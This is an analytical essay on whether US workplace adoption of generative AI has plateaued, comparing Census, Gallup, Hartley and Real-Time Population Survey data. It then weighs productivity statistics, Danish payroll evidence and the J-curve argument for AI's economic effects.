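The Bureau changed its question that November, so nobody could see whether large firms' reported AI use would have recovered under the old wording. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's reasons. In interviews, some respondents thought a question about "producing goods or services" did not apply to their business. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring or accounting. A Census economist told Ramp that they had opposed the change because it would interrupt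 the data series tracking growth since 2023.

Under the new wording, AI use grew most among large firms, where it had appeared to fall in 2025. Their use rose by about 11 points between February and October 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau found no significant change between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees. The 2025 fall may still have been real, since large firms may have ended some trials of AI in production while using more of it in their offices, but any decline was brief.

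A later Apollo post, *AI Adoption Rates Starting to Flatten Out*, extended the claim to firms of every size and to Ramp's payments data. Ramp's index rose by about ten points between December 2025 and October 2026, so this plateau did not last either.

### The August 2026 drop in the RPS

The table compares the RPS with Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a quarterly series based on employees from a randomly recruited panel.

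| Quarter | RPS, for the job | RPS, any purpose | Gallup, a few times a year or more | Gallup, a few times a week or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 45% | 23% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 40.7% | 55.9% | 46% | 26% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 43.4% | 57.9% | 50% | 28% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45.2% | 61.8% | 52% | 30% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 40.5% | 60.8% | 53% | 32% |

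The RPS figures for work up to May 2026 come from a data table that Bick and colleagues publish through the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The table dates from 4 August, before the latest wave, so the August figure comes from Harvard University's tracker. Both sources use the same survey question. Allen's April note gives the same value for November 2025 as the table, so Bick and colleagues had not revised that figure between April and 4 August. They could still have changed the weights when they added the latest wave.

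Sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop. Bick and colleagues had 13,920 employed respondents in the four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, or about 3,480 per wave. If the August 2026 wave was about as large, the calculation is:

standard error of the change = √(0.452 × 0.548 / 3,480 + 0.405 × 0.595 / 3,480) = 1.2 points

The margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 2.3 points, and the drop was 4.7 points. Weighting makes a survey less precise because some respondents count for more than others. If weighting doubled the variance, the margin would be 3.3 points, still smaller than the drop. The variance would have to be about four times as large for chance to be a reasonable explanation.

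Use for any purpose fell by only one point, which is within the margin of error of about 1.9 points. If both results are right, around one in ten people who used generative AI for work in May had stopped by August, but most of them still used it outside work. That would be strange, because no obvious event in those three months drove people to give up AI at work.

The share of work hours spent using generative AI also fell, from 6.3% in the second quarter (FRED Blog, *Does generative AI save time at work?*) to 5.3% in August. About two-thirds of that drop came from having fewer users. The average user's share of working hours fell only from 13.9% (6.3 / 45.2) to 13.1%. Reported time savings hardly changed, going from 2.2% to 2.1% of all work hours.

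FRED Blog concluded from the figures up to the second quarter that existing users were relying on AI more heavily. Among people who had used it for work in the previous week, the average share of work hours spent using it rose from 14.5% in August 2024 (4.1 / 28.2) to 16.1% (6.3 / 39.2). But the August 2024 answer options understated heavy use, so the 14.5% figure was probably too low.

The August 2026 figure might partly reflect the time of year, since the series is not seasonally adjusted and holidays might affect how people answer. But work use was higher in August 2025 than in May 2025, and higher in August 2024 than in November 2024. Comparing each August with the previous one removes any regular seasonal effect. If the August 2026 figure is accurate, work use rose by 3.1 points over the year, compared with 4.1 points the year before, so it was still growing, but more slowly.

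The August drop in the RPS is more likely to reflect an unusual set of respondents than a real decline, although only further survey waves can settle the question. RPS respondents are volunteers, and those who accept an invitation in one fortnight may differ from those who accept in another in ways that weighting does not correct. Gallup's panel is less exposed to this problem, and its figures rose in the same month. The Census Bureau's survey also showed growth over the summer. A switch from telephone to web interviews cannot explain the drop, because the RPS was online throughout.

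### Hartley's survey and Gallup's

In 2025 the surveys disagreed in the opposite direction, with the RPS showing a rise in use and another survey showing a fall. According to Wilkins, the claim that adoption had levelled off drew on a Stanford economist's figures, in which the share of people using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September.

The survey comes from Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. It ran in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026, with 25,146 respondents from the survey company Dynata. Hartley and colleagues repeated several RPS questions word for word, including the one about using generative AI for one's job, but they also included people over 65. They weighted the results to match the workforce on characteristics such as age, race and education. The median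 user reported five hours of use a week, close to the RPS average.

With about 4,200 respondents per wave, sampling error could account for only about two points of a nine-point fall. But the fall followed an even steeper rise, from 30.1% in December 2024 to 43.2% in March and April 2025 and 45.6% in June and July, according to the project's website, Generative AI Economics Research (2025). A 13-point rise in about four months, soon followed by a nine-point fall, looks more like a change in who answered the survey than in how people work. The RPS rose much more steadily, from 31% in November 2024 to 40.7% a year later.

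The July 2026 version of the paper has a much smaller peak. It puts work use at about 30% at the end of the first quarter of 2025, rather than the earlier 43%, and in the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of the year. Hartley and colleagues now describe a sharp rise followed by a plateau, though a footnote still mentions a decline in late 2025. New weights probably account for much of the revision. The survey's estimates may also be too low, because the questionnaire asked about awareness first, an order that lowered the early RPS figures.

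Hartley and colleagues cite falling Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" as evidence of a plateau. This is weak evidence, because regular users can open an app without searching for it. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that visits to ChatGPT's website were flat from September 2025, but that its app users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November, 6% more than in March. Gemini's app users spent about 11 minutes a day, more than twice as long as in March.

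Other surveys show slower growth in late 2025. Kemp, in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, called total use in Gallup's survey flat. Epoch AI found that the share of registered voters who used AI tools at least once or twice a week rose from 36.5% in early summer to 38.9% in November. It called this "essentially flat", although the same pace would add almost six points in a year. In the RPS, however, work use grew more between August and November than in any other quarter.

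The pause in adoption in Gallup's surveys was short. Kemp reported in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that adoption rose from 46% to 50% in February 2026. With samples of more than 23,000 employees, the margin of error for a change is about 0.9 points, so the increase was almost certainly more than noise.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which tracks these surveys, says that Hartley's shows a decrease while the other two continue to rise towards 50%. That description, on a page updated on 18 November 2026, is already partly out of date because it cites the January 2026 version of Hartley's paper and fits the RPS result for May but not for August.

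### What firms expect

The Stanford monitor also reports that the executives forecast few new adopters and less use of generative AI, which suggests that the number of adopting firms is close to levelling off. Firms in the United States, Britain and Germany expect the largest falls in generative AI use. Across all the countries, firms expect the largest increases in data processing with machine learning and in robotics and autonomous vehicles.

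Firms have predicted their AI use fairly well over shorter periods. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% told the Census Bureau that they expected to use AI within six months, and the share using it had reached that level by the end of June. In the winter of 2025–26, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI six months later. The actual share passed 22% in about July, if growth was steady between the Bureau's May and October surveys.

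A three-year forecast is harder to get right. Most of the executives' firms already use AI by the survey's broad definition, so the number of adopters can't grow much, though each firm might use AI more.

### Plateau, pause or midpoint

A few quarters of data rarely show where a technology is on its S-curve. At the midpoint of a logistic curve, percentage growth has fallen to half its initial rate, even though the number of users is rising faster than at any other time. An analyst who looks only at percentage growth could mistake the midpoint for the start of a plateau.

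Suppose 40% of workers use each of three technologies. The first is approaching a ceiling of 44%, with a logistic growth rate r of 1 per year. The second is halfway to a ceiling of 80%, with r of 0.3 per year. The third stops growing for six months and then gains 2.5 percentage points a quarter.

| | Now | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 40.0% | 40.8% | 41.5% | 43.4% |
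| Midpoint | 40.0% | 41.5% | 43.0% | 51.7% |
| Pause | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |

After six months, the three differ by at most three points, which is about the margin of error for a change in a survey the size of the RPS. The one with no growth will have the most users after two years.

The RPS data fit very different estimates of where adoption will level off. From November 2024 to May 2026, work use rose by 1.7, 2.3, 2.3, 3.4, 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points in successive quarters. If the largest increase marked the midpoint of adoption, at about 39%, work use will level off near 78%. If the August 2026 reading is right and work use stays there, the ceiling is in the low 40s. Neither estimate is reliable, because the differences between the quarterly increases are within the margin of error.

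### More use without more users

The number of users can level off while total use keeps growing.

In a hypothetical company with 100 employees, 40 use AI. In the first year, 38 of them have $20-a-month subscriptions and two programmers each spend $500 a month on agents, so the monthly bill is $1,760. A year later, the programmers each spend $5,000 a month and nothing else has changed. The bill has risen about sixfold to $10,760, but a survey would still show that 40% of employees use AI.

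In late 2025 and early 2026, ChatGPT gained users more slowly while AI companies' revenue grew faster than ever. Gallup found the same pattern among workers in the technology industry. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the share who used AI at all rose only from 76% to 77%, but the share who used it at least a few times a week rose from 50% to 57%.

Use has become more frequent outside the technology industry as well. Among all employees Gallup counts as users, the share using AI at least a few times a week rose from 51% in August 2025 (23 / 45) to 60% a year later (32 / 53). The RPS shows little change in hours per user, so people may be using AI on more days but for less time each day. Some may also be giving work to agents, but too few workers use agents for this to explain much of the difference.

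If other people come to use AI as much as the heaviest users do, a flat number of users is a poor guide to AI's future effects, because people who already have a chatbot can start using it for much more of their work. If heavy use suits only a few occupations, spending will slow once workers in those occupations have given AI all the tasks they can, and the number of users will be a better guide to AI's effects on the rest of the economy.

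Gallup's figures by industry partly support both views. Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and August 2026, daily use of AI rose from 31% to 44% of employees in technology and from 16% to 24% in professional services, but only from 12% to 16% in the workforce as a whole. Daily use is spreading beyond technology to other office work, but in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks, no more than 17% of employees use AI every day.

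More employees also say their employer has adopted AI. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that the share who said their organisation had integrated AI tools rose from 41% to 47% in the second quarter of 2026, while the share who didn't know stayed at about one in five. Among employees of organisations that had introduced AI, the share who said it had improved their productivity was 65% in both February and May. The share who strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked rose from about 10% to 14%.

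## What the productivity statistics show

If the many employees who say AI makes them more productive are right, the gain should eventually appear in labour productivity (economic output per hour worked). US labour productivity has grown faster since 2023 than it did in the 2010s, but economists disagree about whether AI has contributed.

### From saved time to national output

A chatbot raises national productivity only if it saves a worker time, the worker does something useful with that time, a customer pays for the result and statisticians count it. Any of these steps can fail. In the software firms that Chen and Stratton studied, the extra code waited for review. Two opposing law firms could each use AI to write twice as many documents and leave their clients no better off. Statisticians also find it hard to measure what a hospital or law firm produces. Sytsma (2025) notes in *The Dynamics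 Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* that GDP largely leaves out free services such as chatbots.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good. Sytsma cites trials in which customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour, and consultants finished their tasks 25% faster. But researchers usually pick tasks that suit AI, so an economy-wide estimate has to come from surveys. According to Harvard University's tracker, American workers used generative AI for 5.3% of their hours in August 2026 and would have needed 2.1% more hours without it:

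2.1 / 5.3 = 0.4 hours saved per hour of use

An hour of work with AI therefore accomplishes as much as about 1.4 hours without it. The ratio was much the same in late 2024, when Bick and colleagues estimated that AI saved 1.4% of all work hours. Dividing that by 4%, the midpoint of their range for the share of work hours spent using AI, gives 0.35 hours saved per hour of use.

How much the savings add to output per hour depends on what people do with the time:

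gain in output per hour = time savings × share of the saved time that goes into more work

| Saved time that goes into more work | Gain in output per hour | Gain if equipment stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Half | about 1% | 0.6% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The last column accounts for the machines, buildings and other equipment that people also need to produce more. The usual approximation multiplies the increase in labour by labour's share of income, which was 53.8% in late 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026), so 1% more labour raises output by about 0.54%. The bottom row assumes that people rest at work. If they went home early instead and their employer recorded the shorter day, output per hour would still rise by about 2%.

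These gains have built up over the three years and nine months since ChatGPT's release, so even the full 2.1% is less than 0.6 percentage points of growth a year.

In World Bank slides based on his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan gave a lower estimate of the increase in labour productivity, 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. He started from the old range of 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours, so he must have assumed a 25% gain for each hour of use. With the same assumption, the corrected range for 2024 gives 0.25 to 1.75%, and the hours for August 2026 give 1.3%. The remaining difference from 2.1% comes from workers' higher estimate of their own gains.

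### How far to trust reported savings

A government survey gives similar results. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, published in August 2026, reports that in a survey that March, 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work. Of these, 70% had used it in the previous week, and the Bureau asked this smaller group how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it.

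| Extra hours needed without AI | Share of that week's users |
|---|---|
| Less than one | 25% |
| One to two | 31% |
| Three to four | 15% |
| More than four | 15% |
| None | 10% |
| AI made the work take longer | 3% |

Suppose people saved the midpoint of the range they chose, those in the top group saved six hours, and those whom AI slowed down lost one hour. The average saving is then about two hours. The previous week's users made up 38.5% of all workers (0.55 × 0.70), so in a 40-hour week:

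0.385 × 2 / 40 = 1.9% of all hours

The result is 1.6% if people in the top group saved only four hours, and 2.2% if they saved eight. This range is close to the RPS figure, although the Bureau used a broader definition of AI that included voice recognition.

The agreement makes it less likely that an unusual sample explains the RPS result, but both surveys ask people to imagine a week without AI. In early 2025, developers in METR's study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. People may also count work they would otherwise have skipped, and they are unlikely to subtract the time a colleague spends correcting what the chatbot wrote. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported a much smaller average productivity gain, 0.29% over three years.

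### Pay and hours in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) extended their Danish study with a second survey and with official payroll records, which don't depend on anyone's guess about time saved. The records run up to two years after ChatGPT's release. For the surveys, they invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. Those invited worked in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development.

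The two economists then compared users with non-users of similar age and experience in the same occupation:

effect of chatbots = change in users' earnings since November 2022 − change in non-users' earnings

Humlum and Vestergaard found that users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users without such encouragement, and other users earned 4% more. Both groups of users had already earned more before ChatGPT came out. By December 2024, earnings and recorded hours had changed no differently for users than for non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. They also found no effect on the earnings of people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change how many people they employed, including people early in their careers.

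The first version of the study, from 2025, ruled out effects of more than 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). The 2026 version is less definite about the size of any effect and focuses more on how work has changed.

The study is strong evidence that chatbots had not changed pay or hours much by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about productivity, because it did not measure output. The researchers had firms' financial data only up to 2022. An employer whose staff produced more could have kept the gain as profit or lowered its prices.

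The study could have missed a small effect on pay, judging by a rough comparison with the American figures. In late 2024, Americans who used generative AI in a given week saved about 5% of their hours, based on reported savings (1.4 / 27). If Danish users had saved as much and their pay had risen in proportion, Humlum and Vestergaard would have detected the increase, but an increase a third as large would have been within the 2% limit.

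About 85% of users in the survey spent some of the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks, so the bottom row of the table above seems to describe few people. Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI, though. Around 35% of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or making sure its use complied with rules, and many teachers reported that they now had to detect homework written by AI. If a chatbot saves a teacher an hour of lesson planning, but the teacher then spends an hour checking whether pupils used one for their homework, productivity has not changed.

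*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose after ChatGPT's release in occupations highly exposed to language models. The paper compared occupations by how much AI could affect them and had no data on who used it, so something else in those occupations could have raised pay. The Danish comparison of users and non-users within an occupation is the better test.

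### The official figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labour productivity by dividing businesses' inflation-adjusted output by the hours worked. The table gives the bureau's figures for nonfarm businesses, except in the first two quarters of 2026, where it gives the San Francisco Fed's estimates for all businesses.

| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% a year |
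| 2022 | −1.5% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| First quarter of 2026, annualised | 0.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026, annualised | 1.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualised | 3.6% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The latest quarterly figure, 3.6%, comes from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It may rise, because the government later revised economic growth for that quarter up to 4.3%, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The annual figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Bureau first put growth in 2025 at 2.2%, and the lower figure comes from Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which reprints another Bureau release.

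From 2023 to 2025, productivity grew by an average of 2.4% a year, clearly faster than before the pandemic. But productivity had fallen in 2022, so growth in 2023 started from a low base. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so recent growth is closer to a return to normal after a weak decade than to a boom.

Labour productivity can rise without better technology if employers buy more equipment for each worker, the workforce becomes more skilled, or people and machines are used more intensively. Economists subtract these contributions and call the remainder utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity (TFP). It is the usual measure of how much better an economy has become at turning inputs into output. Li (2026), in *SF FedViews*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco report, gives these annual growth rates. The last column is the difference between the first two.

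| Period | Output per hour | Adjusted TFP | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3 points |
| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.8 points |

Output per hour grew one percentage point faster after 2022, but total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of that. Investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly twice as much as before.

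The most recent figures are weaker. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts TFP growth before the adjustment at 1.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Utilisation rose by about 1.5%, so adjusted TFP fell by 0.4%. The economy is unlikely to have become less efficient during a year of rapid progress in AI, so a fall like this probably reflects measurement error or investment that the statistics miss. Economists can't directly observe how hard people work, and the estimates vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

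The increase of 0.2 points a year is about what we would expect from the time workers report saving. If equipment stays the same and workers spend all the saved time on more work, productivity rises by 1.1% over almost four years, or 0.3 points a year. If they spend half of it on more work, the gain is 0.15 points a year. The match could easily be a coincidence, since an effect this small is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

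### The case that AI is already visible

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the take-off in productivity was "finally visible". The government had just lowered its count of jobs added in 2025 by 403,000, while its figures showed GDP growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson estimated, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?*, that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the average of the past decade. In March, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, that the newest national data showed signs of gains from AI and that the economist Jason Furman now agreed with Brynjolfsson.

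Later data weakened the argument. Brown's chart shows GDP growth of 0.2% in the fourth quarter, which included a long government shutdown. Official productivity growth for 2025 was 2.1%, although growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5%, closer to Brynjolfsson's estimate. Growth almost stopped in early 2026, then recovered in the third quarter.

Torsten Slok took the opposite view at the time, saying that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, 2026). He found no sign of it in employment, inflation, or the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm, which gives him an interest in the answer but does not affect the numbers.

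Brynjolfsson also has a bet with the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Growth averaged about 2.2% a year up to the end of 2025, so Gordon will win only if it averages roughly 1.2% or less over the remaining four years. But Brynjolfsson could win mostly because of growth unrelated to generative AI, since the period covered by the bet began almost three years before ChatGPT's release.

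### Other explanations for faster growth

The timing makes it less likely that AI caused most of the faster productivity growth. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, dates the start of the faster growth to mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and while investment in AI was still small. People had also started more businesses and changed jobs more often during the pandemic, which could have moved workers to more productive firms. Syverson thinks AI may have begun to contribute since then, and that this will become more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts.

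Data centres are another possible cause. When a company spends billions on chips and rents them out, the economy has more equipment for each hour worked, which raises labour productivity even if workers elsewhere are no faster. Sytsma found that the contribution from extra capital rose from about 0.3 percentage points a year in the 2010s to 0.9 after 2022. Some of this increase comes from building AI systems, but it is weak evidence of how much other businesses use them.

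The composition of the workforce has changed too. If employers hire fewer beginners, the average worker becomes more experienced and output per hour rises, even if no individual worker becomes more productive. Sytsma estimates that a more skilled workforce has added 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth since 2023, up from 0.2 in the 2010s.

In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, attributes the rise in productivity to the business cycle. During the pandemic, many firms kept more staff than they needed because they expected demand to recover. When they later let the extra workers go or stopped replacing those who left, output per hour rose without any new technology. CSIS found that growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus staff. None of six measures of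 an industry's exposure to AI predicted the slowdown in hours or faster productivity growth.

That is good evidence about 2023 and 2024, but the industry productivity data end there, before most firms had adopted AI and before agents were common. Firms can also get rid of surplus staff only once, so if productivity keeps growing at more than 2% a year into the late 2020s, this explanation will look much less convincing.

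Revisions add to the uncertainty because they can be as large as the effect that economists are looking for. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked since early 2024, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. It first estimated growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, while Used Car News gives 1.8%.

### Industries that use more AI

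If AI raises productivity, industries that use it heavily should improve more than the rest. Syverson compared each sector's AI adoption in the Census Bureau's survey with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth:

contribution = sector's productivity growth × sector's share of all hours worked

Sectors that used more AI improved more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail doesn't fit the pattern, because its productivity accelerated a lot even though few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong. Syverson admits that leaving it out is "thin statistical ice", since dropping the point that fits worst will strengthen a correlation.

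Li made a similar comparison using slightly different years and got less encouraging results. Professional services contributed more to growth than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, did not. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) found much faster growth than usual in the information sector, which includes software publishers and internet companies. Both results can be right, because Li measured contributions to national growth and the information sector employs few people.

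A gain should appear first in the information sector, where workers spent 14% of their hours using generative AI in late 2024. If each hour of use saved 0.4 hours, their output per hour would rise by 5.6%, or about 1.5 points a year since ChatGPT's release. In leisure and accommodation, where the share was 2.3%, the same calculation gives only a quarter of a point a year. The St. Louis Fed's finding fits this, but productivity in the information sector could also have risen because of investment in data centres or because technology companies cut staff after hiring too many people in 2021.

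### Computers and the 1990s

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995, 14 years after the IBM PC came out, and then ran at around 3% a year for almost a decade. If generative AI took equally long to raise productivity growth, the surge would begin in about 2036.

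Counting users instead of years gives an earlier date. About 44% of workers used a computer at work in 1992, roughly three years before productivity surged, and generative AI reached that level in the first half of 2026. If productivity depends on how many people use a technology, a comparable surge would begin around 2029. The surge could take much longer if productivity depends on hours of use and on how firms organise their work, because computers probably took up far more of the working day in 1992 than generative AI does now.

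Economists had trouble recognising the 1990s productivity surge when it began. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that treats the economy as switching between long periods of high and low productivity growth. Based on labour productivity data through 2025, the model gives a 57% chance that the US is in a high-growth period, but based on total factor productivity (TFP) the chance is only 21%. With data only up to 1997, labour productivity also gave the higher probability, but neither measure was conclusive, even though the boom had already started.

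This is a reason not to dismiss the recent figures, but mixed signals also occur when no boom follows. CSIS notes that output grew by about 5% a year in the late 1990s, up from a normal 3%, while in 2022–2025 output grew at its usual pace and growth in hours worked slowed. The rapid growth in the third quarter of 2026 looks more like the 1990s, but it is a single quarter.

### The J-curve

Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock explain such delays with the productivity J-curve, in which measured gains come only after firms have reorganised. Training staff and redesigning procedures are investments, but most accounts record only their cost.

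Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a day, and for a year it assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. It sells 95 units a day, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. Statisticians don't count the redesign as output, although they would have counted an office if the five had built one instead. The next year all 100 return to their usual work and, with the new procedures, produce 108 units a day. Measured productivity rises by almost 14% (108 / 95), which overstates the improvement because the previous year's figure was too low.

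The three economists found that the understatement could last well over a decade for earlier technologies. A small amount of reorganisation would be enough to hide AI's current effects. If the average American worker spent 24 minutes a week on training, testing tools or rewriting procedures, that would take up 1% of all working hours and cancel half of the reported time savings. The Danish survey shows that some of this is happening, since about a quarter of new AI-related tasks involved integrating chatbots into the workplace.

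The J-curve has the drawback of fitting almost any weak productivity figure. A firm that wastes a year on a useless AI project shows the same initial fall in productivity as one preparing for a large gain. Slok wrote that there might be a J-curve for AI, but added that there might not be.

Weak national figures are therefore poor evidence for slow diffusion in particular. Apart from any hidden investment, the effect of AI on output per hour is its share of work hours multiplied by the gain for each hour of use, and very different economies can give the same result:

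| | Share of hours with AI | Gain per hour of use | Effect on output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very useful but little used | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Widely used but not much help | 50% | 4% | 2% |

The effect could grow several times over in the first economy as people use AI for more of their work, but it can at most double in the second unless the technology improves. The United States is close to the first according to the RPS figures, but the 40% gain is based on workers' own estimates. If the true gain is 10%, AI has so far added about 0.5% to output per hour, and both slow diffusion and small benefits explain why the effect is small. To measure the true gain, researchers would need to link records of who uses AI to their employers' output. The Danish registers come closest to this, but they had no company accounts for any year after ChatGPT's release.
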